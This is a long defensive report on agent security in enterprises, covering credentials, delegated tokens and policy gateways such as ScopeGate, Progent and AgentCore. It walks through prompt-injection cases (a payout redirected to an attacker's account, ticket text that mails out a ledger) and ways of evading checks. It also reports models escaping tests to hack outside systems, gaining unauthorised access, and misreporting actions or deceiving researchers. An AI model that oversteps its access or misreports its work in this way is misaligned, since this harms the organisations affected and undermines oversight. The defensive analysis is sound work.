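- OpenAI said on 21 July that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a test.
- Anthropic disclosed nine days later that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems in three incidents. One of them went undetected for months.
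- Meta said on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached another company's systems during a cybersecurity test.

The incidents affected outside organisations, and nobody had planted instructions to make the models leave the test. But they happened during testing, and some of the tests asked models to solve hacking problems, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent that reconciles invoices would break into another system. TechTarget observed that several models exploited an accidental opening, such as an internet connection or a configuration error, to pursue the goal they had been given. This is more relevant to an ordinary company, because an enterprise agent with an overly broad account has such an opening from the start.

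OpenAI has treated this kind of overstepping as a reason to withhold a product. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other whether it accurately reported the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

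These accounts do not include how often either model overstepped. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra to customers is evidence of a risk it found before release. The two failings are worse together, because a user who relies on an agent's incomplete account of its work may never learn that it searched a manager's mailbox, and so cannot object.

### Why harm may go unrecorded

Harm enters the public record only if someone notices it, traces it to an agent and discloses it. If companies managed each step half the time, only one case in eight would become public. The true rates are unknown and surely differ between kinds of harm. People notice an outage within minutes, but when a clerk reads a colleague's salary through an agent, nothing breaks and the colleague has no way to notice.

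The harm is hard to trace because the target system's log may record the maker or the agent instead of the person who made the request. If someone investigates the clerk's reading of the ledger, they will find what looks like an administrator viewing figures that administrators are allowed to see, and will probably close the case. If the investigator instead blames the administrator for what the clerk did through the agent, the company will record the incident as employee dishonesty, and the agent's role won't appear in any statistics.

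When only the agent is recorded in the log, an investigator may mistake a person's deliberate request for a malfunction. The company might then correct the agent's instructions but leave that person free to try misusing another agent.

Better records on the agent platform could fill these gaps, but many companies lack them. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit every action an agent takes.

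Even when a company knows that an agent was involved, it may attribute the incident to another cause. Amazon blames the Kiro outage on access controls, so a list of AI incidents based on companies' own descriptions would omit it. A few months later, Amazon held a meeting about a series of outages on its website and app. Internal documents had named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone removed the reference before the meeting, according to a CNBC report that Nolan cites. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it. The reference may have been removed because it was wrong, but outsiders have only the earlier draft and Amazon's statement to judge by.

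Errors can also inflate incident counts. A survey respondent may count a blocked request as an incident, and an automated alert may flag a harmless deletion. The available figures don't show whether missed cases outnumber false ones.

The absence of known victims is therefore more reassuring for some attacks than for others. No exploitation of BodySnatcher was known when AppOmni published it, and the attack creates a new administrator account that a ServiceNow customer can look for. A clerk who reads the ledger through the supplier agent leaves no such trace, so a company could search its ledger's logs thoroughly and still find nothing wrong.

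## Which identity and builder controls close these gaps?

A company may never find in its logs that a clerk used an administrator's access, so preventing this is more reliable than looking for it afterwards. The most direct control in Copilot Studio is a setting that stops agents from using their makers' credentials.

### Blocking maker credentials

By default, makers in Copilot Studio can choose either end-user or maker credentials. An administrator can remove the maker-credential option for one environment or a group of them. Microsoft warns that this immediately switches all tools in those environments to end-user credentials, including those of agents already in use.

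The next time users start a conversation after the change, the agent asks them to sign in to the service behind a tool, unless it can reuse an existing sign-in. If a clerk asks the supplier agent about a payment, the ledger now checks the clerk's rights and refuses the request. The block also affects people whose access was harmless, such as Duffy's colleagues, who would need their own ServiceNow access.

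The block covers automated flows as well as connectors, and Microsoft says it prevents the use of any stored credential, including API keys. It is less clear whether the block covers computer use, the tool that operates a Windows machine and runs on maker credentials by default. Microsoft says "all tools" change, but its more detailed list includes only connectors, built-in actions and flows. A company that uses both the block and computer use should test them together.

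The main drawback is that unattended agents stop working. Every tool call now needs a user who can sign in, so an agent that reconciles invoices overnight fails because it has no credentials. Triggers that run on a user's credentials, which Microsoft planned to preview in July 2026, might eventually allow some of these agents to work again, but according to Microsoft's page on the block, every trigger must involve an active user.

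Companies can limit this drawback because the block applies to environments, not to the whole organisation. They can turn it on wherever staff chat with agents and keep unattended agents in a separate environment that few people can use. That environment must be outside any group that has the block, because a group's setting overrides the settings of the environments in it.

Microsoft has announced several dates for the block's general release. A notice of 27 August 2025, copied in cloudscout.one's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2025), gave 19 September, and a second notice, on 8 October, gave 30 October (cloudscout.one). According to Microsoft's release plan, the feature entered public preview on 3 September 2025 and was due for general release in August 2026. Microsoft's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2026), a roadmap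 entry from July, still listed it as in development. Another notice, reposted by itelio, gave 25 August 2026.

The feature has probably left preview, because that date has passed and Microsoft's instructions for the setting carry no preview label, but none of these documents confirms the release. Preview status matters to cautious companies because Microsoft says preview features are not meant for production use. Administrators can check for the setting in the Power Platform admin center, under the environment's Copilot Studio features.

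Microsoft has also planned a less drastic control. *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026) describes a check that would stop makers from sharing agents that rely on maker credentials but still let them build and test those agents. The check was in development in July 2026, with general release planned for September. It would also apply at publication, so it might block an agent that runs nightly and that only its maker can use.

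### A separate account for unattended agents

An unattended agent can run on an agent identity instead of its maker's sign-in. Suppose the company moves the nightly reconciliation to a separate agent whose account can only read the ledger. That agent can't use the administrator's other rights, and it keeps working if the administrator leaves.

Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* explains how an agent gets access under its own identity through Entra Agent ID. The platform first proves its own identity to Entra ID, with no user involved. According to Microsoft, the agent then has the permissions an administrator assigned to it directly. These permissions aren't limited by any user's rights, so an agent with broad permissions can use all of them on every run.

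An administrator can narrow an agent's access where the target system supports it. Microsoft began a public preview of agent users in Dataverse, the Power Platform's database, in May 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). An administrator links an agent's identity to a Dataverse user, gives that user security roles and can follow the agent's actions in the audit logs. The reconciliation agent could have a role that covers invoices but not payroll.

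A separate account does not control who can use the agent, so the company also has to keep clerks from chatting with it or check who is asking.

Newer accounts give agents more of what an employee has. Moore (2026), in *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*, announced accounts for agents that belong to an organisation and outlast any one person's role. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* reports that the October 2026 preview can give an agent a mailbox and a presence in Teams. A mailbox helps an agent handle supplier queries, but if it accepts outside mail, it also lets strangers send planted text directly to the agent.

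A company's existing sign-in rules for employees may not cover agents' user accounts. Microsoft's Conditional Access, for example, can block a sign-in that looks risky, but KBY Technologies notes that a policy aimed at users does not apply to these accounts. Policies for agents need additional licences and do not apply when software signs in with an API key.

### A token that names both the clerk and the agent

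When a user is present, the agent can receive a token that carries the user's rights and also identifies the agent. It does this through token exchange, in which software presents one token and receives another. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) distinguishes impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the new token identifies only the user, so the receiving system cannot tell that an agent is involved. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the receiving system can tell that it is acting for the user.

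Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes the exchange in Entra Agent ID. Applied to a clerk's question about a payment, it works like this:

1. The clerk signs in to a chat application, which receives a token for the clerk.
2. The application sends that token to the agent's blueprint, a parent application from which a company creates agent identities.
3. The blueprint proves its own identity to Entra ID and obtains a second token for the supplier agent.
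4. The agent sends both tokens to Entra ID and asks for access to the ledger.
5. Entra ID checks that the clerk's token is for this blueprint and that the second token belongs to this agent. If so, it issues a token for the ledger.

The ledger can then apply the clerk's rights and record the agent's part in the request. If an attacker steals a token for another service and tries to use it in this exchange, the check in the last step rejects it.

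Agents cannot ask users to approve new permissions during this process. An administrator has to approve them on the blueprint in advance, and the agents created from it can inherit them. A hostile co-maker therefore cannot extend an agent's permissions beyond what the administrator approved merely by adding a payroll tool. However, if the administrator approves payroll access on the blueprint for one agent, other agents that inherit the blueprint's permissions may get it too.

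*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), proposes a similar arrangement using the IETF's existing internet standards. The draft and Microsoft's tokens use different field names for much the same information.

| What the ledger needs to know | Field in the IETF draft | Field in Entra tokens | Example |
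|---|---|---|---|
| Whose rights apply | `sub` | `oid` | The clerk |
| Which agent is acting | `client_id` | `azp` | The supplier agent |
| Which system the token is for | `aud` | `aud` | The ledger |

Kasselman and colleagues require the target system to use both the user's and the agent's identity when deciding whether to allow access. They also require logs to record both identities, the requested action and the decision. An investigator could then trace an entry in the ledger's log to the clerk and the agent, which is impossible when the agent uses its maker's credentials.

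The language model must not have access to any of these credentials, according to the draft. Planted text cannot make a model reveal a token it has never received. The platform can attach the token when it makes the call, after the model has chosen the tool.

### Limiting a token to one system and one task

In a token exchange, the agent can name the system where it will use the new token and the access it wants there. It should make a separate request for each system. Jones and colleagues explain that a single request for several kinds of access at several systems asks for all of that access at every system. An agent that wants to read tickets and write ledger entries could therefore also ask to write tickets and read the ledger. The token in their example lasts one minute, which leaves a thief little time to use it.

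Limiting a token to one task is harder. Ordinary access tokens usually work for many transactions, so someone who finds one in a log could use it to start a new transaction. Kasselman and colleagues recommend transaction tokens for requests that pass through several internal services. These tokens can include the details of a single transaction, such as the amount. A service that receives a token for a 200-euro payment cannot use it to pay 2,000 euros or to make another payment.

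Someone still has to decide what access a task needs. A request to "deal with today's tickets" might require only the ticket system, or it might also require the ledger and email. Under the draft, the agent decides this in a planning step before it requests access, but how it decides is outside the draft's scope. If the model plans after reading the tickets, it may request any permissions named in an instruction planted in them. Setting the limits on the platform before the model reads the tickets, and requiring a new grant if the task needs more, is safer. OpenAI gives similar advice for sensitive actions.

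Kasselman and colleagues say that the service that issues the tokens must authorise a new grant, even if the user has clicked "approve" in the agent's own chat. It can do this by sending a notification to the user's phone. In the BodySnatcher attack, such a notification would have gone to the real administrator instead of the attacker. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that asking for confirmation partway through a task may need further design work.

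Token exchange can also make it harder for a company to cut off access quickly. Jones and colleagues point out that the new token is not tightly linked to the old one, so cancelling the clerk's original token does not necessarily cancel the ledger token. Short token lifetimes reduce this problem but do not remove it.

### How settled are the standards?

RFC 8693 is an established OAuth standard, but the agent draft is still a work in progress. Six people who work for companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta published version 03 as individuals in July 2026. An IETF working group on the identity of software workloads has since adopted it and replaced it with its own draft, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, according to an IETF record last updated on 9 September (Kasselman and colleagues). Adoption means the group is developing the proposal and may still change any of the requirements described here.

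Existing standards also let products identify an agent in different ways. McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that these standards have no consistent way to show who is acting for whom. In McGuinness's proposal, `client_id` identifies only the registered application, and a separate field, `act.sub`, identifies whoever is using the delegated authority. A ledger that looks for the agent in `client_id` could therefore misread a token from a system that follows this proposal.

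A company's own agents might not already work this way. Microsoft's agent tokens are valid only within one customer's tenant, and the tools of a Copilot Studio agent do not necessarily use the agent's Entra identity.

More general guidance is also developing. In August 2026 OpenAI listed the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* and the AI Agent Standards Initiative among the frameworks that people are extending to cover agents. The first is from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software risks, and the second is from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST has also summarised responses to a request for information about agent security, but the summary does not set requirements. OpenAI recommends giving agents identities separate from those of employees and recording which person, agent and task lay behind each action.

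### What the clerk and the administrator can still do

These options change effective authority in different ways. As before, T stands for the agent's tools, and U, M and A for the rights of the user, the maker and the agent's own account. With a delegated token that permits a set of actions G, the agent can do only what its tools, its user and the token all allow, or T ∩ U ∩ G.

| Option | Effective authority | When the clerk asks | When the administrator asks |
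|---|---|---|---|
| Maker credentials | T ∩ M | Read tickets, read the ledger, send external mail | Read tickets, read the ledger, send external mail |
| End-user credentials, which the block enforces | T ∩ U | Read tickets | Read tickets, read the ledger, send external mail |
| Agent identity limited to tickets and the ledger | T ∩ A | Read tickets, read the ledger | Read tickets, read the ledger |
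| Delegated token for summarising tickets | T ∩ U ∩ G | Read tickets | Read tickets |
| Delegated token for answering a supplier by email | T ∩ U ∩ G | Read tickets | Read tickets, read the ledger, send external mail |

End-user credentials and delegated tokens both stop the clerk from reaching the ledger, but only a token limited to the task also protects an administrator who asks for a summary of the day's tickets. If a customer has planted an instruction in a ticket to mail out the ledger, the agent can't carry it out because it has no token for the ledger or the mail system, even though the administrator is allowed to use both.

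Michael Scott, the security chief at Immuta, argues in *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* (Zorz, 2026) that an agent should not inherit everything its user can access. He would trust agents less than the employees they serve, because an agent may complete a task in a way that nobody anticipated when granting the permissions.

The protection fails when the administrator's task needs the same permissions as the attack. To answer a supplier's question, the agent may have to read the ticket, look up a payment and send an email. Planted text in that ticket can then redirect the email. The token correctly identifies the administrator and the agent, but it does not record that the planted text prompted the call. Stopping this requires another control, such as a check on the email's recipient.

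Delegated tokens can also keep access limited when one agent calls another. In the invoice case from Surapani and colleagues, the finance agent paid with its own access. If it had needed to exchange the inbox agent's read-only token for one that allowed payment, the token service could have refused because the payment was outside the original task. This works only if the finance agent cannot use its own account instead.

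### Who may build, share and publish

A company that cannot block shared credentials everywhere can limit who may publish agents that use them. ChatGPT's workspace settings have separate permissions for using, building and publishing agents, for publishing them with shared connections, and for using them in Slack (OpenAI). A company could let most employees build agents and publish those that run as the person using them, while allowing only a small group to publish agents with shared connections.

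Restricting the permission has a drawback similar to that of Microsoft's block, because agents in Slack need shared connections for their apps. A company that limits the permission to a few people will probably have to involve them whenever another team wants an agent in Slack. Those people can also still connect a personal account instead of a service account.

Copilot Studio's new Viewer role helps with the more basic mistake of making someone an editor when they only need to see how an agent is doing. According to Microsoft's *Agent Sharing amongst makers* (2026), a Viewer can see an agent's analytics and evaluations. Colleagues who want usage figures therefore no longer need a role that lets them rewrite and publish the agent.

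Review before publication can catch problems that roles do not. Scott says Immuta requires a review before employees can publish an agent or use a new integration. For the supplier agent, a reviewer could ask why an agent that answers support questions needs external mail, whose account each tool uses and who will be able to use the agent. Someone other than the maker should be accountable for the decision, preferably with input from the people responsible for the ledger.

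Automated checks can support this review but not replace it. Microsoft (2026) plans an indicator that warns makers about policy restrictions and missing evaluations while they build. Software can flag a connector that company policy forbids, but it can't determine whether the support team has a good reason to see supplier payments.

Agents need further review after their first approval, because an editor can add a subagent the next day and a connector's supplier can add an action that changes data. OpenAI recommends a new review whenever an agent gains tools, data access or autonomy, and recommends keeping new actions unavailable until the responsible person has assessed them. Reviewing every change to an agent's wording would be slow, and OpenAI warns that excessive friction can push employees towards tools with less oversight. A reasonable compromise would be to review every agent that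 uses shared credentials or sends data outside the organisation, and to let makers publish simple read-only agents that use end-user credentials without review. Changes to an agent's tools or credentials should still trigger a review, because a hostile editor could otherwise publish a harmless version and make it harmful later.

### Inventory and retirement

A company can only review the agents it knows about. OpenAI recommends keeping an inventory that records each agent's accountable owner, its purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. To reveal privilege escalation, the inventory should also record which credentials each tool uses and who can use the agent.

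Companies on Copilot Studio can start with the list of agent identities in Entra, but it is incomplete. Some older agents use a different kind of account, and agents made with Agent Builder, a separate tool in Microsoft 365 Copilot, have no Entra agent identity (Microsoft). KBY Technologies reports that Microsoft began gradually migrating older Copilot Studio agents on 24 August 2026. Until the migration is finished, companies that count identities will undercount their agents. ChatGPT administrators can see which agents exist in a central console and export each one's full configuration.

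When an agent has no owner, the company has to find one or retire it. Microsoft planned to make owner reassignment through the Power Platform API generally available in March 2026. A new owner should also check the connections the agent's tools use, because changing the owner does not necessarily replace the former maker's credentials.

To retire an agent, an administrator should first unpublish it so that nobody can start new work. Revoking its credentials is a separate step. OpenAI warns that stopping a task may leave a token valid elsewhere, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. Deleting a Copilot Studio agent also deletes its Entra identity, so KBY Technologies advises exporting the audit trail first. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026) lists a soft-delete feature for agent identities, which should make an accidental deletion easier to undo. After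 deleting the agent, someone still has to revoke any maker sign-in or API key that its tools used.

Regular checks matter more when agents have their own accounts, because these agents keep running after their makers leave. This is useful while the company still needs them, but a forgotten agent can keep its access indefinitely. KBY Technologies therefore recommends giving every agent identity an owner, a purpose and a review date.

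## How can each tool call be checked before it runs?

An agent can have an owner, a review date and a token limited to its task, and still send money to the wrong account. Mellafe Zuvic gives the example of an agent that can change which account receives a merchant's payouts. The merchant's real account is `acct_MERCHANT_001`, but after reading planted text, the agent calls the payout tool to switch to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. The choice of account is the only thing wrong with the call, because the company meant the agent to have this tool, the credential is valid and the account number is correctly formed.

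### Choosing tools and checking values

An agent's builder chooses its tools in advance, which Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating. Per-call authorisation checks each tool request the model makes, including the values in it. Capability gating can't solve the payout problem, because removing the tool would also stop honest changes, and keeping it would allow a change to any account.

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it matters to check the values in a tool call as well as the choice of tool. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, some with planted instructions. Rules that allowed any use of the tools a task needed would have let through the calls required by 99 of 609 attacks, compared with one attack when the rules also fixed the exact values. Those values came from the benchmark's own answers, which no company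 has for its real work, so the result is an upper limit on what checking values could achieve.

### What three agent frameworks check

Developers often build agents with frameworks, which are libraries of ready-made code. Mellafe Zuvic looked for a default check that would refuse a call if its values were not allowed, and found none in specific versions of the public code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe.

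| Framework | What it checks by default | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The tool exists and, in common cases, the values have the right form | Whether the values are allowed |
| LlamaIndex | The tool exists | Whether the values are allowed |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The action is on a fixed list and within the scope of the Stripe key | Whether the amount, customer, payment or redirect address is allowed |

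Developers can add their own checks. LangChain, for example, supports human approval of a call. It also runs callbacks, which are code that can observe a call but can't reliably block it. In LlamaIndex, a request for a tool that doesn't exist returns an error message to the model but doesn't raise a security alert.

Mellafe Zuvic then connected real LangChain tools to a mock payment system and supplied a fixed model output containing the payout change. LangChain ran the call and the account changed. A companion test on LlamaIndex had the same result.

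This gap isn't a defect in the frameworks, because a general-purpose library can't determine which accounts a merchant trusts. Mellafe Zuvic presents it as a matter for hardening, not as a vulnerability. The danger is that a developer may think a short tool list and a restricted key are enough. The audit didn't cover Stripe's remote servers, which may make further checks, or platforms such as Copilot Studio.

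### How often models attempt a forbidden call

The missing check matters because models do attempt unauthorised calls. In a companion sandbox test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic found that 12 cheaper models attempted such calls at a mean rate of 0.603, and 15 flagship models at 0.189. These rates measure attempts rather than actual breaches.

Price is only a rough guide to how often a model attempts the forbidden call. GPT-4o mini attempted it every time and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did, but the cheaper and more expensive groups both included models that attempted it often. The comparison has no confidence interval, and the cheaper group consists of models that Mellafe Zuvic judged suitable for high-volume work, not models that particular companies are known to use.

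The wording of the planted text can make a large difference. A separate test compared a crude instruction with one that presented the same action as necessary for the user's task.

| Model | Attempts after a crude instruction | Attempts after a task-related instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28.3% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 57.1% |
| Mistral Large | 2.7% | 45.9% |

A company that tested Gemma only with crude instructions would have concluded that it was safe. The effect isn't universal, since the rate in Spanish fell from 24% to 4% with Latam-GPT, a model adapted for Latin America. All the scenarios in this comparison came from one author, lasted a single turn and delivered the planted text in the same way.

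### How ScopeGate decides

ScopeGate is a program by Mellafe Zuvic that sits between the model and its tools. It compares each proposed call with a written policy, and no language model takes part in the decision:

1. **Scope.** If the policy doesn't list the tool, ScopeGate refuses the call.
2. **Allowed values.** Some fields have a list of permitted values. The payout to `acct_ATTACKER_999` fails here, because the list contains only `acct_MERCHANT_001`.
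3. **Money ceiling.** The amount of a payment or refund must be a finite number between zero and the ceiling.
4. **Idempotency key.** This is an identifier that lets a payment system recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. If the policy requires a key and the call has none, ScopeGate refuses it.
5. **Default deny.** The call runs only if it has passed every check. An error at any stage also leads to a refusal.

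For a call to tool t with values v and amount a, the policy supplies a list of tools P, a list of permitted values Aₖ for each restricted field k, and a ceiling c. The call runs only if:

t ∈ P, vₖ ∈ Aₖ for every restricted field k, 0 ≤ a ≤ c, and any required key is present.

An earlier version of ScopeGate rejected an amount of money only if it exceeded the ceiling. This let through the special value NaN ("not a number"), because any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. The current version requires the amount to be within the allowed range, so it rejects NaN.

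The algorithm checks that an idempotency key is present, but the payment system still has to detect reused keys. The algorithm also ignores any field the policy doesn't restrict, so a policy that limits only who can receive an email, for example, leaves the email's contents unchecked.

### Why the policy must come from outside the model

Planted text can change the account the model proposes, but ScopeGate compares that account with a list the text can't change. If the model also supplied the list, the same text could corrupt both. Mellafe Zuvic therefore excludes model output from a policy at every stage, including when someone drafts it, when a session starts and when the software refreshes it.

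An attacker could get around ScopeGate by changing the data it relies on, a route that is easy to overlook. Suppose a company copies its approved accounts from the vendor file every night, and an agent can edit that file. A planted invoice could lead the agent to replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and the next copy would put the attacker's account on the approved list. ScopeGate would then permit the payment, even though its code worked correctly.

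A policy enforced outside the model works regardless of why the model made the call. If someone has tampered with the model so that a certain phrase triggers a payout, ScopeGate refuses that payout just as it would refuse one caused by a planted message.

### What the ScopeGate tests found

Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 prepared evasions, including invisible characters, look-alike letters, misspelt tool names and malformed amounts. ScopeGate allowed none of them. In a second test, the model GLM-5.2 acted as an attacker that received the reason for each refusal and could adjust its next attempt. Of its 40 attempts, 29 were unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. Another nine were malformed, and the other two were harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed.

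In a payment simulation, each of three models attempted the forbidden payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate refused every attempt. In a control test with two of the models, it allowed all ten legitimate calls.

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. The code refuses any account missing from the list, so these tests mainly check for bugs. The prepared evasions had already exposed the NaN bug, which Mellafe Zuvic fixed before reporting 0 of 48. Ten legitimate calls are also too few to show how often ScopeGate would block legitimate calls. Even if they were a random sample, zero refusals would be consistent with a true refusal rate of up to about 26%. A merchant that had really changed banks would be refused until someone updated the list.

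*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) reports a larger test of a different policy gateway on AgentDojo. The gateway blocked 523 of the 588 attacks (88.9%) that required a call with side effects. It allowed every call in the benchmark's solution for 91 of 97 legitimate tasks. The test replayed prepared calls, so it doesn't show how many tasks a live agent would have finished.

### Progent's rules for each task

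ScopeGate applies the same policy to every task, so it could permit the subscription renewal in OpenAI's invoice example, where the vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model write rules for each request. The rules allow or forbid a tool call depending on the values passed to the tool, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

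In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. The initial rules allow only a search for that email. The model writes them before it has seen any outside text.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack. The model proposes rules that allow the agent to read mail, look up the user's Slack name and post messages.
3. The agent looks up the name, and the model narrows the Slack rule to messages addressed to it.
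4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

The model's second set of rules gives the agent more access, which an attacker might also want. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions, to compare each proposed policy with the current one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

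A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Otherwise it needs approval, which can come from a person or a preset rule. In the AgentDojo tests, 6% of updates did.

In tests by Shi and colleagues, 39.9% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports that Progent slightly reduced task completion on AgentDojo when there was no attack, from 79.4% to 76.3%. Under attack, completion rose from 54.0% to 61.3%, probably because fewer attacks diverted the agent from its task.

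These results are good evidence that a model can write useful rules, but not that the solver's guarantee works. To simulate a careless user, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, so the solver never stopped one. The initial rules alone reduced attack success to 2.5%, and it fell to 0% when a person reviewed the rules.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that text planted in a tool's result could lead Progent's model to loosen its limits. Shi and colleagues tested attacks aimed at updates to those limits and found that attack success rose only marginally. When updates are approved automatically, Progent still relies on the kind of model judgement that Mellafe Zuvic wants to exclude, but this lets it handle requests for which nobody has written rules.

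Sharma and colleagues tested newer models and found that the quality of the rules depends on which model writes them. When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the rules, the agent completed 87.6% of tasks, the same as without Progent. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, completion fell to 82.5%. At the start of a task, the rules left 34 or 36 of the 609 attacks open, depending on the model, far fewer than the 99 left open by choosing tools alone. Later updates to the rules narrowed access further.

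Some of the remaining access was in the values the agent could set. In one task, the agent had to raise a standing rent payment to 1,200 in response to a landlord's notice. Progent allowed that change, but it would also have allowed the agent to set the rent to 0 or 0.01.

### Amazon's AgentCore

Amazon has sold a product of this kind since 3 March 2026, when it made the policy feature of Bedrock AgentCore generally available. The agent's tool calls pass through a gateway, which checks them against rules written in Cedar, Amazon's open-source policy language. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a rule that permits a call to the refund tool if the username is "John" and the amount is less than $500. The gateway refuses any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that permits it.

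The two conditions rely on data from different sources. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that details about the user come from a sign-in token, which the model can't alter. The amount comes from the model's proposed call, so the rule has to limit it.

AgentCore's gateway also hides tools that the rules would always block. But AWS warns that the gateway may still refuse a call to a listed tool, because the call's values aren't available until the agent makes the call.

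The gateway can check only the calls that pass through it. An attacker who steals the agent's credentials, as BeyondTrust did on AgentCore, may be able to bypass it. The payment system should enforce the ceiling too, as OpenAI recommends. AWS's documentation explains how the checks work but gives no attack success rates, so it can't show how AgentCore compares with Progent in practice.

### Who writes and maintains the rules

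AWS's refund example shows that a rule can differ from what its author meant. The stated limit is "$500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts below 500, so John can't refund exactly $500. The rule also has no minimum, so a call for minus $100 would pass unless the refund tool itself rejects negative amounts. ScopeGate would refuse that call.

AWS uses automated reasoning to catch some mistakes, such as a rule that can never permit anything because it requires a customer to be both Gold and Platinum. It can also show how a change affects a policy. In one example, someone adds a condition to an exception in a discount rule. The change looks stricter, but it permits an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old rule refused. Someone who knows the company's refund policy still has to check whether the refund limit should include $500, because both versions are logically sound and the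 analysis can't determine which is right.

According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), security, compliance and operations teams can write rules without changing the agent's code. Those teams may not know which bank accounts belong to which suppliers, so it makes more sense for finance staff to maintain the approved accounts and payment limits, and for security staff to control who can change the rules. An agent's maker should not be able to loosen the rules alone, because a hostile co-maker could then do so as easily as rewriting the agent's instructions. Progent supports a similar division by applying company-wide rules first, and rules for a particular task can't permit anything the company-wide rules forbid.

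AgentCore also lets an administrator describe a rule in plain English, which a language model translates into Cedar. This conflicts with Mellafe Zuvic's ban on model output in policies. The ban seems too strict here, as long as someone who understands the rule reviews it before it takes effect. The model is translating an administrator's description, not a ticket that an attacker could have written. Progent's updates carry more risk because its model reads outside text during the task.

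Rules need updating as suppliers change banks and companies change their limits. AWS says AgentCore can run a new rule in log-only mode alongside the active ones, so administrators can see what it would have refused before it blocks real work. When a rule blocks a task, OpenAI recommends that operators know which limit applied and what evidence would justify an exception. Without that information, staff may ask for a much broader rule than they need.

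### A ceiling on each refund does not cap the total

A rule that correctly limits each refund can still leave the total unlimited. The forty refunds of 490 euros described earlier would each pass a 500-euro ceiling. An idempotency key wouldn't stop them, because each is a separate transaction with its own key. AWS's *Temporal policies* confirms that Cedar evaluates standard rules against only the current request.

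AWS has added rules that take account of earlier actions and can keep a running total. They are written in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar. InfoQ (2026) relays AWS's example of three $2,000 transfers that arrive together. If the rule adds up only completed transfers, it checks each request against a total that leaves out the other two.

The total also covers only one session, so if an agent issues twenty refunds in one session and twenty in the next, the total restarts from zero for the second batch. The software that calls the gateway supplies the session's identifier. A rule can also look back no more than 24 hours.

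## What can limit a whole sequence of actions?

AgentCore's running totals let a check on one call take earlier calls into account. A company can also prevent a chain before the agent runs by not giving the agent one of the abilities the chain needs.

### Leaving out a link

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three abilities that together let an attacker steal data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts that list into a limit on what an agent may do without supervision.

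| | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Exposure to untrusted content | Can process untrustworthy inputs |
| Access | Access to private data | Has access to sensitive systems or private data |
| Effect | Can communicate externally in a way that could leak the data | Can change state or communicate externally |
| Rule | Never combine all three | At most two in a session, unless a person or another reliable check supervises the agent |

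The supplier agent has all three, because it reads customers' tickets, opens the ledger and sends external mail. To satisfy Meta's rule, the administrator could have it draft replies for a person to check and send. Removing its access to the ledger, or accepting tickets only from trusted senders, would also satisfy the rule but would defeat the agent's purpose.

Ensuring that an agent cannot communicate externally is hard. Willison points out that an agent can send data out by loading an image or offering the user a link, and ForcedLeak used an image. One set of tools can also supply all three abilities. For example, GitHub's MCP server could read public issues that anyone may file, read private code, and publish the result in a pull request.

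The trifecta concerns data theft, so of the five kinds of chain it addresses only data flows, not authority chains, accumulation, inference or commitments. Even then, it covers only flows that start with planted text and end outside the company. It would not prevent the regional customer data in Obsidian Security's example from reaching a SharePoint site that all staff can open.

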